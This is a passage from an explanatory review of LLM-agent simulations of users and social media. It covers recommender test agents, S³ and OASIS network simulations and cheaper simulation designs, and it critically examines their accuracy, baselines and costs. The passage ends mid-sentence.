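Agent4Rec condenses a user's tastes into one summary, so a strong interest can obscure a weaker one. *From Atom to Community* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores each interest as a separate memory, linked to the choices that support it. During training, the agent guesses which of two items the user chose and then learns the answer. Depending on the result, the model revises an existing memory or writes a new one. The software also links similar memories from different users, so an agent can draw on what people with the same interest chose next.

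On a taste test like Agent4Rec's, with two genuine films in 20, the new memory raised precision to 22 per cent, from 15 per cent for GPT-3.5 without it. Picking at random would give 10 per cent. When the agents had to rank ten films, their first choice was right 17 per cent of the time, or 13 per cent when they stored a single summary instead. A conventional recommender trained on the same 100 users, which is much cheaper to run, got 19 per cent.

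### Training against simulated users, and training the users

Some researchers now want to use simulated users to improve recommenders as well as test them. *RecoWorld* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a project involving Meta, proposes a blueprint in which a simulated user who is losing interest tells the recommender what to change. The recommender adapts, and the exchange continues over many turns to try to keep the user from leaving. *More Than a Score* (2026) similarly uses a simulated user's written comments to refine a list of recommendations.

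This makes errors in the agents more harmful. *Autonomous Information Seeking* warns of "training on simulator artifacts", in which the recommender learns to exploit the simulator's quirks. For instance, a recommender trained to keep Agent4Rec's highly active agents browsing would be penalized little for recommending bad films.

Other work trains the simulated users themselves. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VRAgent-R1*, object that most simulators only prompt a model without training it, and that this works poorly for video. They use reinforcement learning and models that process images as well as text. *AlignUSER* (2026) keeps Agent4Rec's page-by-page format and its five recommenders, but trains its agents to imitate recorded behaviour.

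Imitating one action at a time can still produce an unrealistic visit. Tang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior*, therefore reward their agent, RecVerse, for a whole shopping session. Part of the reward compares how often the agent and the real shopper did each kind of thing, such as clicking or buying:

reward = −Σ |*N*(simulated) − *N*(real)| / (*N*(real) + 0.1)

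Here *N* is the number of times each action occurred, and the sum runs over the types of action. If the real shopper clicked twice and the agent five times, the penalty is 3 / 2.1, or about 1.4. Another part of the reward depends on whether the agent chose products from the right categories.

RecVerse takes screenshots of the shop as input and has separate memories for recent screens, events in the session and the shopper's preferences. Smallville's software stored every observation, but RecVerse learns when to write to the event and preference memories, because the same reward covers those decisions. Tang and colleagues compared it with other systems on real sessions from a large East Asian marketplace.

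| Rate | Real shoppers | Agent4Rec | AlignUSER | RecVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking | 9.1% | 23.4% | 2.5% | 7.8% |
| Viewing an item's page | 29.6% | 80.7% | 4.1% | 32.9% |
| Adding to cart | 15.9% | 55.1% | 1.4% | 20.0% |
| Buying | 13.5% | 31.0% | 0.6% | 4.9% |

Agent4Rec's agents are far too eager and AlignUSER's far too passive, while RecVerse's behave much like real shoppers except when it comes to buying. The formula may be part of the reason, since an agent loses 10 points for buying something when the real shopper bought nothing, but only 0.9 for missing a single real purchase. However, the formula has the same imbalance for adding to the cart, which RecVerse's agents do slightly too often.

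Matching these rates is easier than predicting what a particular person will choose. RecVerse's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 7 per cent for picking the exact products. People who compared its sessions with real ones preferred the real ones 74 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the best earlier system that used screenshots. Perfect imitation would give 50 per cent.

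### AgenTwin: choosing among similar products

In *AgenTwin*, Venkatraman, Tran and colleagues at Amazon (2026) built simulated shoppers that can operate a phone. Their memory has four parts: past events, general knowledge, the latest nine interactions, and images or other input from the screen. The main change is that the agents compare all the products on a list at once, as shoppers do when they weigh prices and reviews, and a second agent checks whether the choice fits the stated reasons.

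The test was harder than Agent4Rec's because the wrong answers resembled the right one. The agent saw five similar items, one of which the real user had bought or watched. These are the shares of correct first choices, where guessing would give 20 per cent:

| Agent design | Clothes, shoes and jewellery | Pet supplies | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville's design | 20.5% | 23.5% | 32.3% |
| RecAgent | 17.1% | 19.0% | 50.0% |
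| AgenTwin | 20.5% | 22.3% | 52.1% |

AgenTwin's first choice for clothes was hardly better than a guess. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that product titles resemble each other more than film titles do. The films also come from MovieLens, which language models may have memorised, and picking the most famous of the five films might often give the right answer. Success with films is therefore weak evidence that an agent can predict which shoes someone will buy.

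The agents did much better at reproducing an average emotional reaction. Venkatraman and colleagues repeated an experiment in which people read either neutral news or articles that presented Latinos as a threat. The threatening articles raised negative emotion by 1.18 points among 128 people and by 1.20 among 128 agents with matching demographics. The agents' answers varied less, with a standard error of 0.11 compared with 0.20 for the people.

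## S³: news, emotion and attitudes spreading through a social network

*S³* (Gao, Lan and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when agents pass news on to each other, rather than each reading it alone as in AgenTwin. S³, short for Social-network Simulation System, appeared in July, three months after Smallville. It simulates thousands of social media users, based on real accounts, who react to posts about a controversial event.

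S³ replaces Smallville's map with a network of followers. An agent has no location and perceives only posts from the accounts it follows, rather than nearby people and objects. When it reposts something or writes its own post, that post goes to its followers, who react in turn.

The change also makes the simulation easier to check. Isabella's party had no real counterpart, but a social media platform records who posted what and when, so Gao and colleagues could compare how news spread in the simulation with how it actually spread. Many later projects made no such comparison. Of the 35 simulations that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed, 15 relied entirely on subjective checks.

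### Building users from real accounts

Gao and colleagues used keywords to collect posts on two topics. They made the users who wrote these posts into agents and added accounts connected to those users. They kept a follower link only if both accounts were in the set.

| | Gender discrimination | Nuclear energy |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 8,563 | 17,945 |
| Follower links | 25,656 | 77,435 |
| Posts | 103,905 | 229,450 |

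By these figures, the average agent follows only three or four others, far fewer than most people follow on a real platform. Each user's traits must be inferred from an average of about 12 or 13 posts. Many users probably have fewer, since activity is usually uneven. In the data that Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) collected from the Chinese platform Weibo for *Integrating LLM and Diffusion-Based Agents for Social Simulation*, only 128 of 6,247 users had enough recorded activity for a language model to simulate them.

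Each profile contains a gender, an age and an occupation. Accounts often don't state these, so Gao and colleagues used ChatGLM, an open language model, to estimate them. They tuned it to estimate gender on a public dataset of personal descriptions, and it was right 71 per cent of the time. They tuned it to estimate age on English-language blogs, and its average error was 7.5 years. They did not tune it for occupation, and they report no accuracy for those estimates. It produced 1,016 different jobs, which they used a language model to group into ten categories. If the gender estimates are equally accurate for the simulated users, nearly three in ten agents have the wrong gender, which could matter in a simulation of how people react to gender discrimination.

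### Which posts an agent remembers

Each agent has a memory pool that keeps the highest-scoring posts. The score is a weighted combination of three factors, as in Smallville, but only the recency factor works much the same way in both.

Smallville scored a memory's relevance by comparing it with the agent's present situation. S³ instead compares a post with the user's profile, because Gao and colleagues expect young people to care more about entertainment and middle-aged people more about politics. A post's relevance therefore stays the same when the agent's situation changes, and what each agent remembers depends partly on a generalisation about age.

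The third component, which Gao and colleagues call "message authenticity", replaces importance. It depends only on whether a post came from an account the user follows, a mutual follower, the platform's recommendations or the user's own past posts, so a false rumour gets the same score as a true report from the same account.

### Updating emotion and attitude

Each agent in S³ has a state that changes as posts arrive, but no daily plans or reflections. In the gender discrimination simulation, the state is an emotion level (calm, moderate or intense), and every agent starts calm. In the nuclear energy simulation, it is a positive or negative attitude, and the language model infers the starting attitude from the user's profile and earlier posts.

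Gao and colleagues describe the updates as a Markov process, in which the next state depends on the present one and not on the route the agent took to reach it. In outline,

*s*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*s*(*t*), profile, history, posts received at *t*)

where *s*(*t*) is the agent's emotion or attitude at step *t*. Including the user's history makes this looser than a strict Markov process. A conventional model would use fixed probabilities for *f*, such as a 10 per cent chance of going from calm to moderate. S³ uses a language model, so the wording of a post can affect the result. A separate decay coefficient controls how fast emotions fade.

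The model then decides whether the agent reposts, writes something new or does nothing. If the agent writes, the prompt includes its profile and its current emotion or attitude. The whole procedure combines several methods:

| Step | Method |
|---|---|
| Inferring gender and age | ChatGLM, tuned on labelled examples |
| Inferring occupation | Language model, prompted without tuning |
| Selecting posts for memory | Weighted score |
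| Updating emotion | Language model, with a decay coefficient |
| Setting and updating attitude | Language model |
| Reposting, writing or staying silent | Language model |
| Delivering posts | Fixed follower network |

Gao and colleagues prompted either GPT-3.5 or ChatGLM-6B. They say they used both prompting and tuning to simulate emotions, attitudes and behaviour, but they do not specify which decisions relied on a tuned model.

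### How well S³ predicts individual users

Gao and colleagues first tested single decisions against what the real users did.

| Topic | Prediction | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender discrimination | Next emotion level | 71.8% | – |
| Gender discrimination | Whether the user spreads the news | 66.2% | 0.667 |
| Nuclear energy | Starting attitude | 74.3% | 0.834 |
| Nuclear energy | Next attitude | 83.9% | 0.857 |
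| Nuclear energy | Whether the user spreads the news | 69.5% | 0.758 |

These accuracies are hard to judge because Gao and colleagues do not report how often a constant guess would be right. For the tests with two possible answers, the table can be used to estimate this roughly, assuming the usual definition of F1. For starting attitudes, by this estimate, 65 per cent of all cases were positives that the model got right, 10 per cent were negatives that it got right, and the remaining quarter were errors. Always answering "positive" would therefore have been right in between 65 and 90 per cent of cases, so the model, which was right in 75 per cent, may have done no better.

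The result for predicting people's next attitude is stronger. By the same calculation, always guessing the same attitude would have been right at most 64 per cent of the time, while the model was right 83.9 per cent of the time. But people often keep the attitude they already have, and Gao and colleagues do not compare the model with a rule that predicts no change.

The figures for the sharing tests imply that users who spread the news made up at least a third of the cases for gender discrimination and nearly half for nuclear energy, whereas most people who see a post on a real platform do not share it. Suppose that 1,000 people see a post and ten share it. A model that is wrong about a third of the sharers and a third of the non-sharers would predict about 337 shares. A model with 66 per cent accuracy on a balanced test could therefore produce far too much sharing in a simulation.

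Other researchers have found weaker results for attitudes. *LLMs are Introvert* (2025) tested language-model agents on three real online events and reported an average F1 of 0.626 for individual attitudes.

Gao and colleagues also compared the agents' posts with the users' real posts and found average cosine similarities of 0.72 and 0.74. These numbers also need a baseline, because two strangers' posts about nuclear energy would resemble each other. Larooij and Törnberg add that similar wording matters little for studying how a platform works, because that depends more on when and how users react to one another.

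### Two events, three kinds of curve

Gao and colleagues then simulated how news of two events spread through the networks. One was the "eight-child mother" case of January 2022, when a video of a mother of eight chained in a shed in China set off arguments about sexual assault and feminism. The other was Japan's decision to release nuclear wastewater into the ocean.

For both events, the number of people who had heard the news rose quickly and then levelled off, in the simulation as in reality. In the eight-child mother case, the real and simulated emotion curves each had two peaks. After the news from Japan, the share of users with a positive attitude to nuclear energy fell sharply and then slowly recovered, and the simulation reproduced the fall and the recovery.

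The information curves are the easiest to match because the number of people who have heard about an event cannot fall and has to level off once few people are left to tell. A later version of the paper, from 2025, therefore compares S³ with two standard models in which nobody reads the posts.

In the independent cascade model, as *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) describes it, each link passes the news on with its own fixed probability. If that probability is *p* for every link and *k* of a user's contacts have shared the news, the chance that it gets through is

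1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.1 and three contacts, this is about 27 per cent. In the linear threshold model, a user joins in once the weighted share of active contacts exceeds a personal threshold. Gao and colleagues measured the average squared gap between the real and simulated curves, along with their correlation:

| Model | Nuclear energy: error | Correlation | Gender discrimination: error | Correlation |
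|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear threshold | 0.081 | 0.965 | 0.065 | 0.982 |
| Independent cascade | 0.075 | 0.971 | 0.074 | 0.966 |
| S³ | 0.103 | 0.967 | 0.051 | 0.996 |

Both simple models had smaller errors than S³ for nuclear energy, but S³ had the smallest errors for gender discrimination. The correlations are above 0.96 for every model, so they are little help in judging which is best. On this evidence, reproducing how many people hear the news does not require a language model. According to *Ahead of the Spread* (2026), some later systems keep a standard spreading model and use language-model agents only for key users.

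The case for S³ is stronger on emotion, which those two models do not represent. Its error on the emotion curve was 0.051, slightly lower than the 0.060 of its best rival, a neural network that needed half the data for training. On attitudes, the same network did much better than S³, with an error of 0.060 against 0.182. Simple rules, such as adopting a random neighbour's view, did badly on both.

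### Was it a prediction?

Gao and colleagues describe S³ as "zero-shot" in these comparisons of emotion and attitude, meaning that they did not train it on examples from the task. But the curves are not forecasts, because both events had already happened and the researchers chose users by searching for people who had posted about the topic. A forecaster would have to choose users before knowing who would join the discussion. The simulation also started from real data, and the researchers do not explain how they chose the decay coefficient. If they adjusted it to match the real emotion curve, the simulated curve is partly fitted to the data.

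The real emotion curve also came from a language model, which labelled the emotions in people's posts. If language models tend to mislabel certain phrases as angry, the same error could appear in both the real and simulated curves and make them look more alike.

The model's training data might also have included how the events turned out. Larooij and Törnberg warn that a language model asked to simulate a historical event can instead reproduce it from its training data. Japan announced its decision in April 2021, and GPT-3.5's training data ran until that September, so it could have included public reactions. The eight-child mother case came later, but the training data for ChatGLM-6B, released in 2023, might have covered it. S³ compared better with the simple spreading models on the later event, which is slight evidence against memorization as the reason for its success. Gao and colleagues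 do not report testing for memorization.

Support for nuclear energy may also have recovered because of the language model itself. *GASim* (2026) describes earlier work in which language-model agents naturally converged on a factual consensus. If GPT-3.5 tends to describe nuclear energy as fairly safe, its agents might drift back towards a positive attitude whatever their neighbours post. As with RecAgent's converging film scores, a control group of agents that never interact would show how much of the recovery came from the network.

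*GA-S³* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of S³ on 30 online events from 2024. Its predictions of each event's views over seven days were off by 69 per cent on average, about the same as those of an older model without agents. The researchers' own system, in which each agent represents a group of people, was off by 16 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to S³, because Gao and colleagues had built a network for each topic, whereas this version used the same 1,000 agents for every event and scaled up the results. But a forecaster who does not yet know who will join in would have to do something similar.

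It is also unclear how much the curves would vary between runs, because Gao and colleagues do not report this. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) ran a fuller test, simulating four posts on networks of 1,000 agents, with 100 runs for each of 12 starting shares of users who had already posted. Network structure and post content both strongly affected how far a post spread. The effect of content is a reason to use language models here, because a standard cascade model gives a dull post and a shocking one the same probabilities of being shared unless someone changes them by hand. These agents had no memory of their earlier decisions, so memory may not be necessary for studying how a single post spreads.

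### Life without plans or places

S³ drops daily plans, so it needs far fewer model calls per agent than Smallville, which makes networks of this size affordable. At Smallville's cost per agent, simulating 17,945 agents for two days would cost more than a million dollars. S³ also simulates only actions that a platform records.

But the agents have no schedule, so they are never asleep or at work when a post arrives. This affects the timing of the curves, because real people may see a post hours late or miss it. The agents also cannot hear the news from a colleague at lunch. In Smallville, Isabella could invite customers because her job put her in the cafe with them, whereas in S³ a post goes to the same followers every time. The agents cannot follow or unfollow anyone, so a user who is furious about someone's posts keeps receiving them.

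The largest omission in S³ is the content that platforms show people from accounts they do not follow. *MIDSim* (2026) criticises older spreading models for assuming that news travels mainly along social links, when algorithms now deliver much of it. The same criticism applies to S³. Its memory has a score for posts that the platform recommends, but posts travel only along follower links, so agents never receive recommended posts.

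This could also make a good match misleading. Suppose half the real users learned about the eight-child mother from a list of trending topics. If the simulated news still reached as many people as quickly, the agents must have passed it on more readily than the real users did. Gao and colleagues suggest adding a recommender system, which is central to later simulations such as OASIS.

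## OASIS: simulated versions of X and Reddit with up to a million agents

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates either X, formerly Twitter, or Reddit, in runs of 100 to a million agents. It adds the recommender system that S³ lacked, so agents also see posts from accounts they don't follow. They can follow, unfollow and mute one another, so the network changes during a run.

### One time step

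The platform is a database with tables for users, posts, comments, likes, follows and mutes, and a log of everything each agent has done. The simulation runs in time steps that usually represent three minutes each. At every step the software picks the agents who are online, sends them some posts, prompts the language model for their reactions and writes the results to the database.

Each agent has a list of 24 probabilities, one for each hour of the day, which determine when it is online. For agents modelled on real accounts, the software calculates them from past posts:

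probability = user's activity in that hour / activity of the busiest user in that hour

If a user posted twice between 8 and 9 p.m. and the busiest user in the group posted eight times, the first user's agent has a 25 per cent chance of acting at each step in that hour. This improves on S³, whose agents were never asleep or at work. But the busiest user in any hour with activity gets a probability of 1, whether it is 4 a.m. or 8 p.m., so the formula reflects who is active at a given hour but largely does not reflect how quiet the platform gets at night.

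In the X version, posts come from two sources. The software ranks posts from followed accounts by their likes. It gives all other posts a score:

score = *R* × *F* × *S*

*R* = ln((271.8 − age of the post) / 100)

*F* = max(1, log₁₀₀₀(author's followers + 1))

*S* is the cosine similarity between the embedding of the post and that of the user's profile and recent posts. *R* is 1 for a new post and falls to 0 when the post's age reaches 171.8 (Yang and colleagues do not state the unit). *F* is 1 for any author with fewer than 1,000 followers and about 2 for one with a million. A new post with a similarity of 0.4 from an author with a million followers therefore scores about 0.8, and ranks above a new post with a similarity of 0.7 from an author with fewer than 1,000.

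The Reddit version ignores personal interests and ranks posts by a "hot score", which Reddit itself has disclosed:

*h* = log₁₀(max(|*u* − *d*|, 1)) + sign(*u* − *d*) × (*t* − *t*₀) / 45,000

Here *u* and *d* are the numbers of up-votes and down-votes, *t* is the time of posting in seconds, and *t*₀ is a fixed date in December 2005. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post with a net score of 100 ranks the same as one with a net score of 10 posted 12.5 hours later. In both versions, the software stores the top-ranked posts, and an agent that refreshes its feed gets a random sample of them.

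### What the agents can do and remember

OASIS offers 21 actions, compared with RecAgent's six. Agents can post, repost, comment, search, look up trending topics, like or dislike posts and comments, and undo most of these reactions. Each experiment uses only some of the actions. The full prompt also includes guidance on when to use many of the actions, and describes doing nothing as what a user wants "most of the time". This probably curbs the kind of eagerness that Agent4Rec's agents showed, but the researchers' wording then partly determines how much the agents share.

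The model outputs a reason and then one or more actions, in a format that ordinary software can run. The agent's memory stores the posts it has seen, their like and comment counts, and its own past actions with the reasons for them.

OASIS keeps two of Smallville's four modules, with a short self-description as the profile and this record as the memory. It replaces the daily plan with the activity probabilities, and Yang and colleagues describe nothing like reflection. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025), which uses OASIS to study colluding agents, calls the default agents short-sighted because they lack reflection, and adds both reflection and a shared group memory.

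The agents run on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, so the researchers paid no fee per call. The agents, the platform and the language model run as separate programs that exchange messages through a queue. Each request has its own identifier, so the system can work on other requests while one agent waits for an answer. A manager program distributes the requests evenly across the available processors.

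### Where the users come from

For some experiments, Yang and colleagues collected the profiles, follow links and recent posts of real X accounts and had GPT-3.5 write a fuller description of each user. They could not collect a million accounts, so they generated the rest. The software draws an age, a personality type, a profession and some interests from published statistics, and a language model turns these into a name, a short biography and a persona. The software draws each trait independently, without accounting for correlations such as how few teenagers are doctors.

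Each generated user draws two topics of interest and may follow any of 196 real, widely followed "core users" who share one of them. The probability of following each eligible core user is 0.2 in the paper's main text and 0.1 in its appendix. Under this procedure, generated users do not start out following one another, so at first their posts can reach others only through the recommender.

### Repeating 198 real cascades

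The main test against human data used 198 cascades from two collections of Twitter rumours. A cascade is the tree of reposts that grows from one original post. Yang and colleagues turned the 100 to 700 users in each cascade into agents, republished the original post, and let the agents like, repost, follow or do nothing. They ran each simulation for up to 50 steps and compared it with the first 150 minutes of the real cascade.

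They measured a cascade's scale (how many users took part), its depth (the longest chain of reposts) and its maximum breadth (the most users at the same distance from the original post). If 50 people repost a singer's message and three others repost one of those reposts, the depth is 2 and the maximum breadth is 50. For each measure, the error is

error = √(average of (simulated − real)² over all minutes) / final real value

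The error was around 30 per cent. For a cascade that reached 200 people in 150 minutes, the simulated scale would typically be off by about 60 people. The simulation did not consistently overestimate or underestimate scale or breadth, but its cascades were clearly too shallow. Yang and colleagues suspect that their simple recommender captures how a popular user's post reaches many followers but not how intermediate users pass it along.

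An error of 30 per cent is less impressive given how OASIS chose its agents. Every agent represented someone in the recorded repost tree, so the simulation left out people who saw the post and ignored it. The simulated cascade could therefore never exceed the final size of the real one, and the simulation tested when people repost much more than whether they do. S³ had a similar problem.

Yang and colleagues also repeated two of the simulations ten times. The results were fairly stable when the original post was the only one in circulation. But when 33 other posts were circulating, far fewer than on a real platform, only six of the ten runs stayed close to one another.

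In further tests on 28 of the cascades, removing the recommender from OASIS made most of them end early, after a single star's followers had reposted the message. The exceptions were some entertainment posts, whose fans had many follower links to one another. The early endings support the criticism of S³ for relying on follower links alone. Setting every activity probability to 1 also made the match with real cascades much worse, because all the agents acted too often.

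### Opinions that harden

The second experiment tested for group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking to one another. The agents discussed whether Helen, a successful writer of popular westerns, should attempt an ambitious novel that might fail. Their prompts gave them cautious views at the start. Every ten steps, the researchers asked the 196 core users what Helen should do, and GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with that agent's first answer.

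Over 80 steps, the advice became more extreme in its caution. The change was greater in a version of Llama without its safety training, which used more phrases such as "always better".

Nobody compared these agents with people. As with RecAgent and S³, the study also had no control group of agents that never interact, which makes the cause hard to identify. An agent that remembers its own cautious remarks may repeat them more strongly each time, whatever the others say.

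The agents' caution also came from the prompt, and the dilemma comes from a social psychology textbook. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulations, found that both problems are common. About half of the prompts imposed constraints that determined the outcome in advance, and recent language models recognised the underlying experiment in 65.2 per cent of cases. Llama 3 8B is much weaker than the models in that audit, and weaker models recognise experiments less often, so it may not have known the Helen story. A newer model would be more likely to recognise it.

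### Herding after the first vote

For Reddit, Yang and colleagues copied a 2013 experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor on whether an early vote influences later ones. They took 116,932 real Reddit comments and gave some a first like, some a first dislike and some neither. Then 3,600 generated agents read the comments and voted on them for 40 steps.

Comments that started with a like ended with average scores among agents close to those in the human experiment, but comments that started with a dislike ended with clearly lower scores among agents than among people. The agents tended to add dislikes or withhold likes, while people tended to vote these comments back up. Yang and colleagues conclude that humans have "a stronger critical mind".

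The experiment's settings may explain the difference. A program published 200 posts per step, each with up to ten comments. About 360 agents were active at each step, and each read one post, so the average post had fewer than two readers. If the first dislike counts towards the final score, a comment that started at −1 had little chance to recover, whereas people on the real site may have had more opportunities to correct it. The agents may still be more prone to herding than people, but a fair test would need similar numbers of readers.

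### What changed with more agents

To test whether the number of agents affects a discussion, Yang and colleagues repeated the Helen discussion with 196, 10,196 and 100,196 agents, collecting advice from the same 196 core users each time. In the larger groups, their advice was more varied, and GPT-4o-mini judged it more helpful. But GPT-4o-mini had been instructed to reward politeness, professionalism and references to reliable sources. If anything, a simulated argument on X would be less realistic if it improved in all these ways as more agents joined.

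Another experiment used false statements such as "Shanghai is a twin city of Atlanta". As before, some posts began with a like, some with a dislike and some with neither. GPT-4o rated how strongly the agents' comments disagreed with each post. The first vote made no visible difference with 100 agents, but with 10,000, posts that began with a dislike drew clearly more disagreement. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a group effect that grows stronger with more agents.

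| Agents | False posts | New comments per step | Time per step on four A100 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 219 | 14 | 20 seconds |
| 1,000 | 2,191 | 129 | 50 seconds |
| 10,000 | 21,919 | 1,393 | 15 minutes |

The table also suggests that the effect could have been there at every scale and become visible only in the larger samples. The number of posts grew along with the number of agents, so the large run produced more data, but a typical post drew about as many comments as in the small run. With 14 comments per step, each of the three groups of posts got about five, too few to reveal a modest difference.

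The ranking formula may also have affected the results. The published formula multiplies its time term, which is about 13,000 for a post from 2024, by the sign of the net vote. One like would therefore lift a new post to the top of the ranking, one dislike would sink it to the bottom, and a post without votes would score zero. If the software works this way, the first vote changed both how many agents saw a post and the score they saw next to it.

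### A million agents

The largest run had 196 core users and a million generated ones. Yang and colleagues took four news stories, wrote a false counterpart to each, and had the same core user post both versions. The run lasted 60 steps and took up to a week on 24 A100 GPUs.

At each of the 60 steps, a generated agent had a 1 per cent chance of acting. That makes about 600,000 activations, fewer than one per agent. Each agent had a 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 per cent, chance of acting at least once, so more than half of the million probably never did anything. If each step stood for the usual three minutes, the run covered three hours of simulated time. Most real users are also inactive in any three hours, but this is a much smaller undertaking than simulating a million agents like Isabella.

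The agents wrote 733,824 posts. On all four topics, more of them resembled the false story than the true one, and the gap lasted until the end of the simulation. This result points in the same direction as a 2018 study by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, which found that false news spread further than true news on Twitter.

There are only four pairs of stories, so differences in wording could easily explain the result. All four false stories are dramatic and end in hashtags such as "#EducationCrisis", and none of the true ones has a hashtag. The researchers counted a post as related if it shared enough distinctive words with the story, so agents that copied a hashtag would add to the count for the false version. One of the supposedly true stories is also false, because it reports record takings for *Avengers: Forever*, a film that Marvel had not made.

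### A forecasting tool built on OASIS

MiroFish, an open-source program from 2026, uses OASIS to make forecasts. The user supplies a text about a situation, the program creates agents based on the people and organisations in the text, and the agents discuss what will happen. A language model then writes a report.

*SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested it on five real events, including a harassment dispute at a Chinese university and the American tariff increases. The researchers replaced the names and shifted the dates so that a model could not simply remember the outcome. At 25 points in each story, a system had to estimate the probability of later developments and predict when certain events would happen. Each kind of answer was scored out of 100, and always answering 50 per cent or picking the middle of the period would score about 50.

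MiroFish scored 63.1 on average. Doubao, the language model it ran on, scored 63.4 when it answered the questions directly, and GPT-5.5, the best model in the test, scored 75.0. The discussion among agents therefore did not improve on the model's own forecasts, and a better model would have helped far more.

The size of the simulation may be part of the reason. In *MiroFish*, a trial by the advertising group WPP, the tester wanted 100 agents, but the program sets the number itself and created about 25. On the one trading day with a complete run, MiroFish and a single call to a language model both predicted that the American stock market would fall, but it rose. One day is weak evidence, but neither test gives a reason to prefer the simulation to asking a language model directly.

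### A comparison with a field experiment

OASIS has done better at estimating the effect of a change to the feed. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) used it to test ways of getting people to engage with reliable news. The 15,000 agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and read real tweets in random feeds of 40. Some agents got two or four extra news posts in every feed. The researchers compared the results with a field experiment by Yu and colleagues, who had increased the share of news in real people's YouTube recommendations.

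| | Rise in news share of the feed | Rise in news share of engagement or viewing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, two extra posts | 4.93 points | 6.55 points | 1.33 |
| Agents, four extra posts | 9.86 points | 10.98 points | 1.11 |
| People on YouTube | 11.99 points | 16.29 points | 1.36 |

The ratios are similar, which is better evidence than most simulations offer. But the closest match, 1.33, comes from the smaller change, and the change nearest in size to the one on YouTube gave 1.11. The two studies also measured different behaviour, since the agents liked, shared, commented on or followed news while the people watched it.

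Li and colleagues dropped every agent that never acted, which left 2,447 in the control group and more than 2,800 in each of the others. If the groups started at about 3,000 each, the control group lost about 18 per cent of its agents and the others around 5 per cent. Dropping these agents probably made the extra news look slightly less effective than it was, because the control group lost the most agents with no engagement.

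Moving two news posts to the first and third places in the feed had a far larger effect, raising engagement with news to 1.62 acts per step, compared with 0.23 when the same two posts appeared at random places and 0.03 in the control group. In the control group, 70 per cent of engagement went to the first three posts, whether or not they were news. People also pay more attention to the top of a feed, but they scroll, whereas the model receives all 40 posts in one prompt. Li and colleagues warn that some of this concentration may come from the way language models process long prompts. Separating that from the effect of feed position, they say, would take a simulation in which a post's place in the feed differs from its place in the prompt.

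## Ways to simulate large populations at lower cost

Suppose a million agents each call a language model 20 times per simulated day, using 2,000 tokens per call. Together they would use 40 billion tokens a day. At a hypothetical price of $0.10 per million tokens, each simulated day would cost $4,000. A study comparing two platform rules, with ten 30-day runs of each rule, would need 600 simulated days and cost $2.4 million.

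Twenty calls a day per agent is also low. In *AI Metropolis*, Xie, Kang and colleagues (2024) recorded 40 simulated days of Smallville and counted an average of 56,700 calls a day for its 25 agents, or about 2,270 each. The calls were short, at around 665 tokens each, but at the same price a million such agents would still cost about $150,000 a day.

OASIS kept its largest run affordable partly by leaving most agents inactive. Other systems reuse the language model's answers, share them among agents, or make the same model calls in less time.

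### Reusing old decisions

Much of Smallville's budget goes to routine activities. Every morning, the model generates anew the steps Klaus takes to get out of bed and brush his teeth. *Affordable Generative Agents* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) saves such sequences and reuses them.

When the model first splits a plan into small actions, the software stores the actions, the objects they require and the state each object must be in. It then compares the embedding of each new plan with those of earlier plans. If the cosine similarity exceeds 0.97 and the objects are in the right state, the agent repeats the stored actions without calling the model again. For example, Klaus's plan to wake up and complete his morning routine matches an earlier plan to wake up and get ready for the day, so he stretches, washes, brushes his teeth and heads to the library as before.

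Yu and colleagues also shortened the prompts for conversations. Smallville's software retrieved 30 to 45 memories for a conversation, which took up about 2,000 tokens. The new version summarises them in about 100 tokens and adds a note on the relationship, such as "acquaintances" and "friendly". The note also corrected Klaus's occasional mistake of taking Isabella, who runs the cafe, for a fellow student.

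| Simulation | Tokens used, compared with the original design |
|---|---|
| Three agents, reused actions only | 40% |
| Three agents, shorter conversation prompts only | 59% |
| Three agents, both | 31% |
| 25 agents, both | 43% |
| One agent alone in a simulated home | 3% |

The savings shrink as agents meet more often, because Yu and colleagues still use the language model for reactions and reflections. This is a drawback for studies of how people in a large population affect one another. They also measured the savings after several runs had filled the store of saved actions, so a simulation that runs only once would save less.

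In repeated runs of the cheaper 25-agent town, four to 12 agents learned of Sam's candidacy and 12 to 17 learned of Isabella's party. Park and colleagues' single run of the original town fell within both ranges, at eight and 13. The repeated runs also give some idea of how much these numbers vary by chance, which a single run cannot show.

The cheaper agents adapt less to their circumstances. The model still outlines the day, so bad news can change what Klaus plans to do. But if he plans to study as usual, he follows the stored steps regardless of how he feels, because the software checks only the objects around him.

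This loss may be small, because the original agents were repetitive anyway. When Yu and colleagues ran the three-agent town many times, the agents eventually stopped producing new kinds of activity, and chance mostly changed the wording. To add variety, the researchers put random memories into the prompts. When reminded that a toilet was idle, Isabella decided to clean it before her party. The added memories raised token use by only about 4 per cent, but they are a crude substitute for the reasons real people break their routines.

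*Lyfe Agents* (2023), an earlier design for a 3D game world, reports a larger saving, with agents that cost 30 to 100 times less than Smallville's. The two savings are not directly comparable, because the Lyfe agents have a memory that summarises and forgets, and they act in a different setting.

### Letting agents run ahead of one another

Xie and colleagues reduce the waiting between model calls without changing the number of calls. Smallville's clock moves in ten-second steps, and no agent can start a step until all 25 have finished the previous one, so one long conversation delays the whole town. Even when the researchers let all agents call the model in parallel within a step, an average of only 1.94 calls were in progress at any moment.

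Most of this waiting is unnecessary. On average, an agent's next step depended on only 1.85 agents, including itself. An agent in Smallville sees only four squares in each direction, and nobody can cross the map in a single step, so events at the far end cannot affect it for some time. The software therefore makes agent A wait for agent B only if

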